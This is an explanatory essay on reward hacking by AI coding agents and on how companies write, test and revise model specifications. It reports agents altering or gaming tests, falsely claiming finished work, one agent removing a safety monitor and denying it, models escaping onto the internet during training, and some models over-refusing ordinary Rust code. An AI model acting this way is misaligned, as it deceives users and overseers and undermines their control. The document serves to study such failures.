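METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes attempts by OpenAI's o3 and other models to alter tests, find stored answers or interfere with scoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected such attempts in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring program there. On one of those research tasks, o3 eventually made such an attempt in every run.

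Misunderstanding what the user wants does not explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were fine. METR also pays people more for better scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked o3 to use only the methods the designer had probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each wording, so the increase could easily be chance,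 but a large reduction would have been visible.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or found a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by making tasks that nobody could pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one version, they altered a single expected answer. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, as if the same sum had to equal both 4 and 5. They told the agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

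On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions in which one test's expected answer had been altered and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The second figure is stronger evidence that GPT-5 passed tests without doing the task. An agent that sees one odd test might honestly conclude that the description is out of date, but no honest solution can pass two contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

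Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

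### Accurate tests that leave something out

The tests in ImpossibleBench were wrong. Tests can also be accurate but incomplete, which is probably more common. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to recreate an interactive table for web pages as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a library has nothing to click on until it is used in a page.

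In six runs, the agents could not use the tests, and they built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. The tests were available in another 12 runs. The agents used them in 11 of these and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of those 11 runs, at least one of the four main features worked only on the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent delivered no library, yet its final message described the parts as implemented.

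The written instructions called for reusable parts, and in half the runs with tests they also included a warning against treating the tests as the goal. But the tests didn't check for reusability, so that requirement was missing from the agents' objective. Ma and colleagues don't call the result reward hacking, because the tests were sound. For most purposes, though, it is close enough to reward hacking, since the agents got a high score without delivering what the user had asked for. The experiment covers one task and two agents, and it does not show how common the problem is. It also gives a reason to keep the tests, since the agents without them left out dozens of behaviours.

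*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 larger tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the written specification already required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

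Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because combining features is difficult and an agent can fail at it through ordinary mistakes. Their finding that more capable models had smaller gaps fits either explanation. They did find clear cases of gaming, including a supposed compiler that was a 2,900-line list of memorised test inputs. The distinction may not matter much to a user, since in both cases the visible tests pass but the program doesn't work.

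Agents can also build a tester's mistake into the product, because a flawed test becomes a requirement they have to meet. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), one test typed into a web page before the page was ready, and the agent worked around the page's normal mechanisms to pass the test.

### Why training tends to find the errors

A requirements error in ordinary software usually has no effect until circumstances expose it. Ariane's unprotected number conversion was harmless on Ariane 4, and the TCAS rule that limited reversals mattered only when one crew moved against its instructions. Training a model is, in effect, a search for such errors, because the model produces many solutions and training reinforces the ones that score well, whether the score came from good work or from a mistake in the scoring. Zhong and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves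 programs by variation and selection, had to land simulated aircraft. It achieved a perfect score by exploiting a numerical overflow in the simulator, the same type of error that destroyed Ariane 5.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rare exploit can spread. Suppose a model tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and the exploit always passes the tests. Honest solutions pass half the time. After each round, the developers train the model to imitate its passing solutions in the proportions in which they occurred. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts therefore doubles every round:

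| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

If honest solutions passed 99% of the time, only about one attempt in 8,000 would still use the exploit after 20 rounds. So training does not find every error. The model has to find the exploit by chance at least once, and the exploit has to earn more reward than honest work, which is most likely when the task is hard. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) fits this pattern. The agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

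The search can also be useful. Engineers used reinforcement learning to look for encounters in which ACAS X would fail. Similarly, when a model exploits a test, its developers can find the flaw and correct it before releasing the model, provided they notice the exploit. Rogero reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and the company found out only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

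### Agents that report a bad test

The strongest objection to this argument is that a capable model can recognise a requirements error, which Ariane's software could not. A good programmer who gets two contradictory tests asks which one is right. If agents did the same, they would help validate the objective instead of exploiting it.

They sometimes do. Zhong and colleagues tried stricter instructions, which told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Separately, they let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. These are the shares of tasks with contradictory tests on which the agents cheated:

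| Change | Type of task | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software projects | 66% → 54% | – |
| Option to flag the task | Real software projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

These results look much better than those METR got by telling o3 not to cheat. One likely reason is that METR only prohibited cheating, while Zhong and colleagues gave the agents an alternative, which was to flag the task. Without one, an agent that has to keep submitting until it passes has no honest way to finish an impossible task. But the option to flag a task helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that even an explicit ban did not stop models from cheating at simple games. Good instructions clearly help, but how much depends on the model and the task.

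Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the normal versions of the tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept most of the benefit and prevented the crudest form of cheating.

### Changing what the model learns

Better instructions don't change a model's habits, and a habit of exploiting tests may spread to other behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to exploit their rewards in training. According to Rogero, these models also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Errors in ordinary software don't spread in this way. For example, the A320's condition for reverse thrust was wrong at Warsaw, but it did not make the rudder less reliable.

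METR warned in 2025 that penalising cheating detected during training could teach models to cheat in ways the detector misses. It thought it safer to use the detector to find faults in the scoring and then correct them. Detectors also miss many cases of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review the work of agents that had cheated, the reviewers caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on real software projects.

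Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The exploit then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that it should ignore what people want. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the training instruction was present, and almost never after the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained another small model entirely on solutions that exploited tests. Adding the right instructions during training made the model exploit tests less and solve more problems correctly.

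This is an unusual way to handle a requirements error, because the developers keep the faulty reward and change the instructions to match it. They then rely on the model to behave differently when the instructions change back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the protection is only partial in reinforcement learning, and that phrases resembling the training instruction can bring bad behaviour back even when they mean the opposite. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method on recent models, including Claude Mythos Preview.

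### Lower rates in late 2026

Some current models cheat much less than others. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing results from 25 scenarios designed to tempt agents into reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of model and software on small tasks with a tempting shortcut. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though each had only 12 chances.

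*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real work and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That rate is low for any one user, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would see many such cases.

The low rates are good evidence that training doesn't have to produce a model that cheats whenever it can, but weaker evidence that developers have removed the tendency to cheat. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

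## OpenAI's Model Spec: asking the public to check a written specification

People outside an AI company rarely see the reward signals and tests that shape its models, so they can't point out mistakes in them. They can check a written specification if the company publishes it. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. It said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it was still developing a process for gathering and using feedback. The version of 29 October 2026 was the eighth, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the two latest versions by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

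### Goals, rules and defaults

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as it stood in March. The Spec opened with three goals: to release models that are useful to developers and users, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions in a fixed order of priority, the *chain of command*, even when some people would disagree with the result, and not to pursue these goals on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

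The Model Spec's goals resemble requirements, and its rules resemble a specification. The environment assumption is that a model following the rules will serve the goals.

Each rule has one of five levels of authority, which determine who can set it aside:

| Level | Who can set the rule aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | Only OpenAI, for example for a particular product or age group |
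| Developer | A developer who builds a product on the model |
| User | A user who explicitly asks |
| Guideline | A user whose wishes are clear from the context, even without asking |

A user who asks for a comic insult can therefore override the default against abuse, but nobody can override the ban on helping to make a bomb. OpenAI tries to put as many rules as it can at the lowest level, as guidelines, to give users the most freedom. That also limits the damage from a bad rule, since users can override a bad guideline but not a bad root-level rule.

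### Who can change the Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI lists four things that lead to most revisions:

- public comments on the Spec or on how models behave
- problems that employees find during development and testing, including passages that reasonable people interpret differently
- changes to OpenAI's policies on safety and behaviour
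- new products and capabilities

Outsiders can therefore supply reasons for a change but can't approve or veto one.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models do. This keeps the document realistic, but the company partly sets its target by what it expects to achieve. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and corrects either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is right if the conflict has exposed a bad rule, but it would also be a convenient way to hide a failure, which is one reason to publish every version and a list of changes.

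### The 2025 public-input study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more systematic attempt to involve the public. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

Participants judged answers to prompts rather than reviewing the Spec itself. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and showed four answers to each. Three represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

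To find out how the Spec would rank the same answers, OpenAI then built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to apply only the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

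Four answers make six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its list of limitations suggests, 80% agreement means that the ranker and a typical participant put about five of the six pairs in the same order. Random guessing would match three on average. The result is well above chance, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other.

A low figure on one topic is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that most people dislike the rule or that the public is divided. If 60% of people want a chatbot to write explicit fiction and 40% don't, no rule can match the views of more than 60% of them. OpenAI could raise agreement by rewriting a rule that most people dislike, but not by rewriting one on which the public is evenly split.

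The ranker was also an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. It might have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec would test this. If agreement stayed near 80%, the study would be weak evidence about the Spec.

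### From rankings to proposed rules

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted new text. The ranker then re-ranked the answers using the new text, and the researchers kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The reasoning model's proposals overlapped substantially whether it received conversations in large batches or one at a time.

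In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. This method was slower but sometimes better. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

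The automated method has a weakness similar to the one Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. It selects wording that improves a score from one model, but another model or a person might interpret it differently. OpenAI accepts that the results can change with the model it uses.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI already intended but had not stated clearly in the Spec, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals for the next release, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The higher a rule's level of authority, the less likely OpenAI was to adopt a change to it. That is understandable for rules against catastrophic harm, but it gives the public least influence over the rules that users can't override.

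Reviewers also considered risks that the participants had not, such as mass political manipulation. Suppose someone asks for a message to persuade a particular neighbour to vote for a candidate. A participant might reasonably prefer the answer that provides it, but a rule that allows this also allows a campaign to order two million such messages, each tailored to its reader. Similarly, participants could favour allowing erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

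OpenAI lists these isolated judgements among the study's limits. It also never showed participants the final proposals, which seems at least as serious a limit. Their preferences went from a ranking to an explanation, then to a draft rule and finally to an edited one. Each such step can distort requirements, as happened on Mars Polar Lander. OpenAI could fairly cheaply have gone back to a few hundred participants, shown them the proposed rule and some of its less obvious consequences, and asked whether this was what they had meant.

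### How this differs from an engineering review

The reviewers of the TCAS specification included pilots, airlines, equipment makers and the FAA. Each group had a known part in using or approving the system, and a few experienced pilots could speak reasonably well for other pilots. Nobody can speak for ChatGPT's users in this way. OpenAI's sample averaged about 37 people per country outside the United States, too few to establish what people in most of those countries think. It also left out everyone who can't read English, although a chatbot's answers affect them too.

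The TCAS reviewers contributed facts as well as preferences. A pilot could object that an instruction made no sense in a real cockpit. OpenAI's participants could mostly report which answer they liked, so the study was better at finding rules that people dislike than at finding false assumptions about the environment. It would not have shown whether the arithmetic tutor's pupils try again after a hint, because OpenAI would need teachers or data on what pupils did to find that out.

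Showing people behaviour instead of the document was sensible, because few members of the public would read the whole Spec, and those who did might approve a sentence without realising what it implied. The developers of ACAS X also showed pilots the system's behaviour, but they went back to the pilots after changing its cost function, whereas OpenAI asked its participants only once.

No outside body had to approve OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec, whereas the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. A veto does not guarantee a good review, since the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Outsiders in other industries do not always have a veto either, as the Austin school district found with Waymo. Still, a company that needs somebody's approval has to answer their objections, while OpenAI could set its participants' objections aside.

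People can also disagree about the aim itself. Everyone who reviewed TCAS wanted to prevent collisions, though they might disagree about how many false alarms to tolerate. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should write political propaganda may not share any aim that would settle the matter. OpenAI's main answer is to let users change the defaults, and it has suggested that it might eventually offer several sets of them. This works well for tone or viewpoint, where one person's choice has little effect on anyone else. But the people who receive propaganda haven't chosen the setting, so somebody has to decide for everyone, and at present OpenAI does.

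### The revision of 29 October 2026

OpenAI's latest revision reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞 compared the new text with the version of 18 August. These were some of the main changes:

| Subject | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The model must not aim to avoid being shut down | A new root-level section requires it to cooperate with monitoring, correction, replacement and shutdown |
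| Side effects of the model's actions | Root-level rule | User-level rule, which requires "explicit and specific" permission for serious side effects |
| Memory and other context | No separate section | A new section on using past conversations, files and search results |
| Style | Detailed advice on warmth, formatting and speech | Mostly removed |
| Users under 18 | Separate chapter | Section within the chapter on harm |

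The oversight section also prohibits the model from hiding relevant information or evading monitoring, and it extends to human control of future models. The model may disagree with a decision but should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI may well have drafted the section before then.

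The new section on context requires the model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should make its assumptions about users visible and easy to change. This is useful because only the user is likely to notice when an assumption about them is wrong.

OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, but its reasons for this revision were mostly different. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* begins by saying that models are getting smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. 日本時事新聞 links the section on context to the growing use of memory, files and outside tools. Both the product and its environment have therefore changed, and engineers should review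 requirements when either does. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also promised to keep improving the Spec as it learns from real-world use and feedback.

Removing a rule can be as useful as adding one. Ariane 5's developers kept an alignment routine the rocket did not need, and an error in it led to the rocket's destruction. OpenAI seems better at removing outdated rules. An older rule required models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August update removed outdated guidance written for models that predate this kind of reasoning.

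It is less clear that OpenAI was right to weaken the rule on side effects. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the change, though he reports that an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no practical difference. One argument for the change is that users often have good reason to accept side effects on their own files or budgets. But the rule also covers serious effects on other people, and a user cannot give permission on their behalf, though higher-level rules against harm still apply. The change also came a month after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for going beyond its assigned tasks. The changelog line that Mowshowitz quotes records the rule's new level without giving a reason, which makes the decision hard for an outsider to assess, the same problem Leveson's group had with the TCAS pseudocode.

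Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI's claim that it was removing style guidance. The deleted sections included "love humanity" and "be curious", and he would have preferred OpenAI to give them more authority. Whoever is right, such labels matter in a review because people are likely to read a deletion less carefully if they believe it concerns only formatting and tone.

He has a similar complaint about the Spec's list of risks. The list used to separate misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, but now groups them as failures that originate with GPT. He would like to keep them separate. Most engineers would too, because the two problems need different remedies.

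### Examples with obvious answers

The Spec includes short examples of good and bad replies. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same reply, so the examples don't show what to do when considerations conflict.

In one of the new examples, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who previously asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, while flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding.

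Hardly anyone would object to that reply. The case is harder when the user answers "just order it" for the third time that week. GPT must then choose between what the user wants now and what they wanted when they set the rule. The Spec's general principles favour the user's current decision, because GPT should help people reflect without overruling them. An example that applied this to the third lava cake would show readers that following the principle can mean helping a user break their own rule, and some readers would probably disagree.

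The criticism is serious by OpenAI's own standard. In March, OpenAI wrote that good examples should present difficult conflicts and take a clear position on them. Easy examples can still show a model a mistake to avoid, since models can fail in easy cases too, as GPT-4o did when it praised bad business ideas. But they are almost useless for validation, because a reviewer who agrees with an obvious answer hasn't checked anything. The prompts in the public-input study were better for this purpose because OpenAI had chosen ones that people could disagree about.

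Mowshowitz considers most of the line edits improvements, welcomes the section on oversight, and finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, which he thought was solid. He does not think the revision made the Spec much worse.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's written specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution, with OpenAI's rules of action. A description of good character may help a model in situations that no rule covers. But it is harder for reviewers to use than rules, because two people can agree that a model should be honest and caring and still expect different replies from it.

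When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Experts can supply the knowledge that OpenAI's participants lacked, but a company that chooses its own experts can miss objections from people it didn't think to ask. Consulting the models is more unusual. A model may find contradictions or unclear passages in a document that its successors will have to follow, but its approval is weak evidence that the principles are right, since Anthropic had trained it on similar ones.

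Before OpenAI's study, Anthropic ran a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a small model on the result. Participants judged the rules directly, so the rules did not have to be inferred from rankings, but they could not see how a model would behave under each rule when they voted. A study could combine the two methods by letting people vote on a rule, showing them what a model does under it, and letting them change their votes.

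Microsoft, by contrast, published its code of conduct as a draft in September 2026. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the company had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task if it could succeed only by working around the rules. Publishing the draft early gives critics several months to object before it affects any model, which is the normal order in engineering. OpenAI released its October revision as a finished version and then, Constantin reports, asked the public where they disagreed with it.

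Few outside standards exist for judging any of these reviews. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write model specs and identifies eight open problems. In aviation, a company that wants to change collision-avoidance software has to satisfy a standards committee and a regulator, which is partly why the TCAS correction took so long. OpenAI has published eight versions of its Spec in less than two and a half years. At that speed it can correct a bad rule within months, but outsiders have little time to study one version before the next replaces it.

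## Testing written specifications with scenarios

The simplest way to look for flaws in a written specification is to read it carefully, and engineers have usually checked requirements documents this way. Researchers have found that a small team of readers typically misses more than half of the flaws.

### What readers find

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading requirements documents to find faults. They asked 48 graduate students in computer science, working in teams of three, to inspect the requirements for a water-level monitor (24 pages) and a car's cruise control (31 pages). The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second. These faults were either in the original documents or introduced accidentally when the researchers adapted them.

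Some teams worked from only a list of fault types, and others from a checklist of questions, such as whether the document clearly defined every interface. Other teams used a third method, in which each reader followed a set procedure for finding one kind of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions. Researchers in this field call such a procedure a "scenario". "Guided reading" would be a clearer name, because in scenario analysis a scenario is a concrete situation.

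Guided reading raised the share of faults that student teams found from 35% to 51%. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, and guided reading raised the share from 21% to 38%. Checklists, the standard method in industry, did no better than unguided reading. Holding a meeting afterwards did not help either, because teams forgot or dropped about as many faults as they discovered in the meeting.

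Other universities then used the same two documents, with mixed results. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, collected them:

| Where | Participants | Did guided reading find more faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Strathclyde | 50 | On one of the two documents |
| Linköping | 24 | No |
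| Bari | 30 | No |

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio's paper on the Bari experiment, did confirm that meetings didn't help. One suggested explanation for the differences is that the Americans knew the notation better and were more used to cruise control. The cruise-control part of that explanation fits the Strathclyde result badly, since guided reading helped there with the cruise-control document but not with the other one.

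Regnell and colleagues also tested a related method in which one reviewer reads as a user, another as a tester and a third as a designer, with the expectation that each role will notice different faults. Ten students took each role, and the three groups did not differ significantly in which faults they caught. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) found that set procedures did no better than short checklists written for a particular role. Guided reading may help, but nobody has shown convincingly why.

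### Nine teams and one document

Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed the simpler remedy of having several small teams inspect the same document separately and pool what they find, in *N-Fold inspection* (1990). *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) tested this with nine teams and a document containing planted faults.

Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, give the details. The document was a 22-page set of requirements for controlling railway traffic, with 99 planted faults of six kinds. Each team consisted of three students and had six hours. One team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%. (Kantorowitz and colleagues describe the 99 faults as part of the 1990 study, but 77.8% is exactly 77 out of 99, so the later one evidently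 used them too.)

Pooling clearly helped, but less than it would have if the teams' results had been independent. With an independent 35.1% chance of each team finding each fault, nine teams would have found 98% of them. Instead, 27 people spent up to 162 hours on 22 pages and missed 22 faults. This is probably because some faults are hard for everyone to find, so when one team misses a fault, the next team is more likely to miss it too.

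Kantorowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern in shorter documents, including a two-page one for a costume shop with 18 planted faults. Some faults were missing information, such as the definition of an object the document used. Others were missing functions, such as a way to update the inventory in an inventory system, and the rest were contradictions and ambiguities. In one experiment, all seven teams missed three of the 18 faults. Seven or eight teams of final-year students found roughly 80% of the faults in these documents, while the same number of teams with only one year of study found about 60%.

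### The October 2025 stress test

Language models can read a long document in seconds, so a developer can use far more than nine readers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used models to invent difficult situations, respond to them and judge the responses. They reasoned that models trained on a clear specification should respond similarly, so disagreement may point to a sentence that needs work.

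Researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and used three models to write requests that would force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also rewrote each request to make the user favour one value or the other, since neutral questions rarely put much pressure on a model. This produced over 410,000 dilemmas, from which the researchers selected a more varied set of 300,000.

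Twelve models then answered the dilemmas: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus, also one of the twelve, wrote descriptions of seven possible responses for each value in a dilemma, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step matched each answer to the nearest description. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve numbers for whichever value divided the models more. For example, if six models score 5 and six score 1, the disagreement is 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which is possible only if at least two models are three or more points apart. Most of the models differed substantially on more than 70,000 dilemmas.

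To connect this with the document, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, which was then the only detailed specification available to the public. They gave the whole text to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked whether the answers from OpenAI's five models complied. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. These are the results for random samples of 1,000 dilemmas:

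| Dilemmas | All five models passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole set | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| With high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| With high disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models failed about five times as often on dilemmas where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as on the whole set. When the researchers sorted the dilemmas by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, this rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

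If five models give very different answers to a dilemma and all of them fail, it's reasonable to suspect that the specification allows no compliant answer, since at least one of the five should otherwise have complied. But a hard question can also make models disagree and fail for separate reasons. Even among the dilemmas with the most disagreement, at least one model passed in nine cases out of ten. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which dilemmas a person should read, but it doesn't prove that the specification is flawed.

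The judges were not very consistent either. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges scored 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% figure would have been 49.4%.

### Contradictions and vague wording

The examples are more convincing than the percentages. In one group of dilemmas, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. The Model Spec required models to assume the best of users but also restricted harmful information, so a model may break one rule by answering and the other by refusing. Zhang and colleagues call this a contradiction, but also note that the Spec did not list the risks in question. One could therefore treat it as a missing requirement, which OpenAI could supply by stating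 how serious a risk must be to outweigh the benefit of the doubt.

Another example concerned charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges decided that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. It isn't obvious what an objective answer would look like, and the rule doesn't help anyone recognise one.

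The judges' disagreements also helped find gaps in the Spec. A parent with religious objections asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one that contained nothing false. o3 judged the response compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. The Spec needed to state whether a deliberately incomplete answer with no false statements counts as accurate. With the TCAS tables, experts similarly found problems when they had to decide whether a condition mattered.

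Sometimes every answer complied with the specification, but some were clearly better than others. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, all of OpenAI's models refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternatives. The judges rated all the answers compliant, so a developer who looked only at compliance would have no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

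Some disagreements between models have causes other than the specification. Claude 4 Opus refused to plan a course of study in synthetic biology, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety filter that Claude 4 Sonnet did not have. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, which is an ordinary technique despite its name, while smaller models wrote it. Rewriting a specification would not fix either problem. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things, so disagreement among models with the same specification is better evidence of a problem in the specification.

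### Automatic tests and repairs

OpenAI's scenario tests, called Model Spec Evals, use a small number of example situations to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. They help the company see where its models depart from the text. This is mostly verification, because the tests are written on the assumption that the rules are right, so a model can pass every test of a bad rule. The tests are still worth having, since OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without any evaluation for sycophancy, which the Spec already prohibited. They can also help with validation if people outside the company read the replies that count as correct and say which ones they disagree with.

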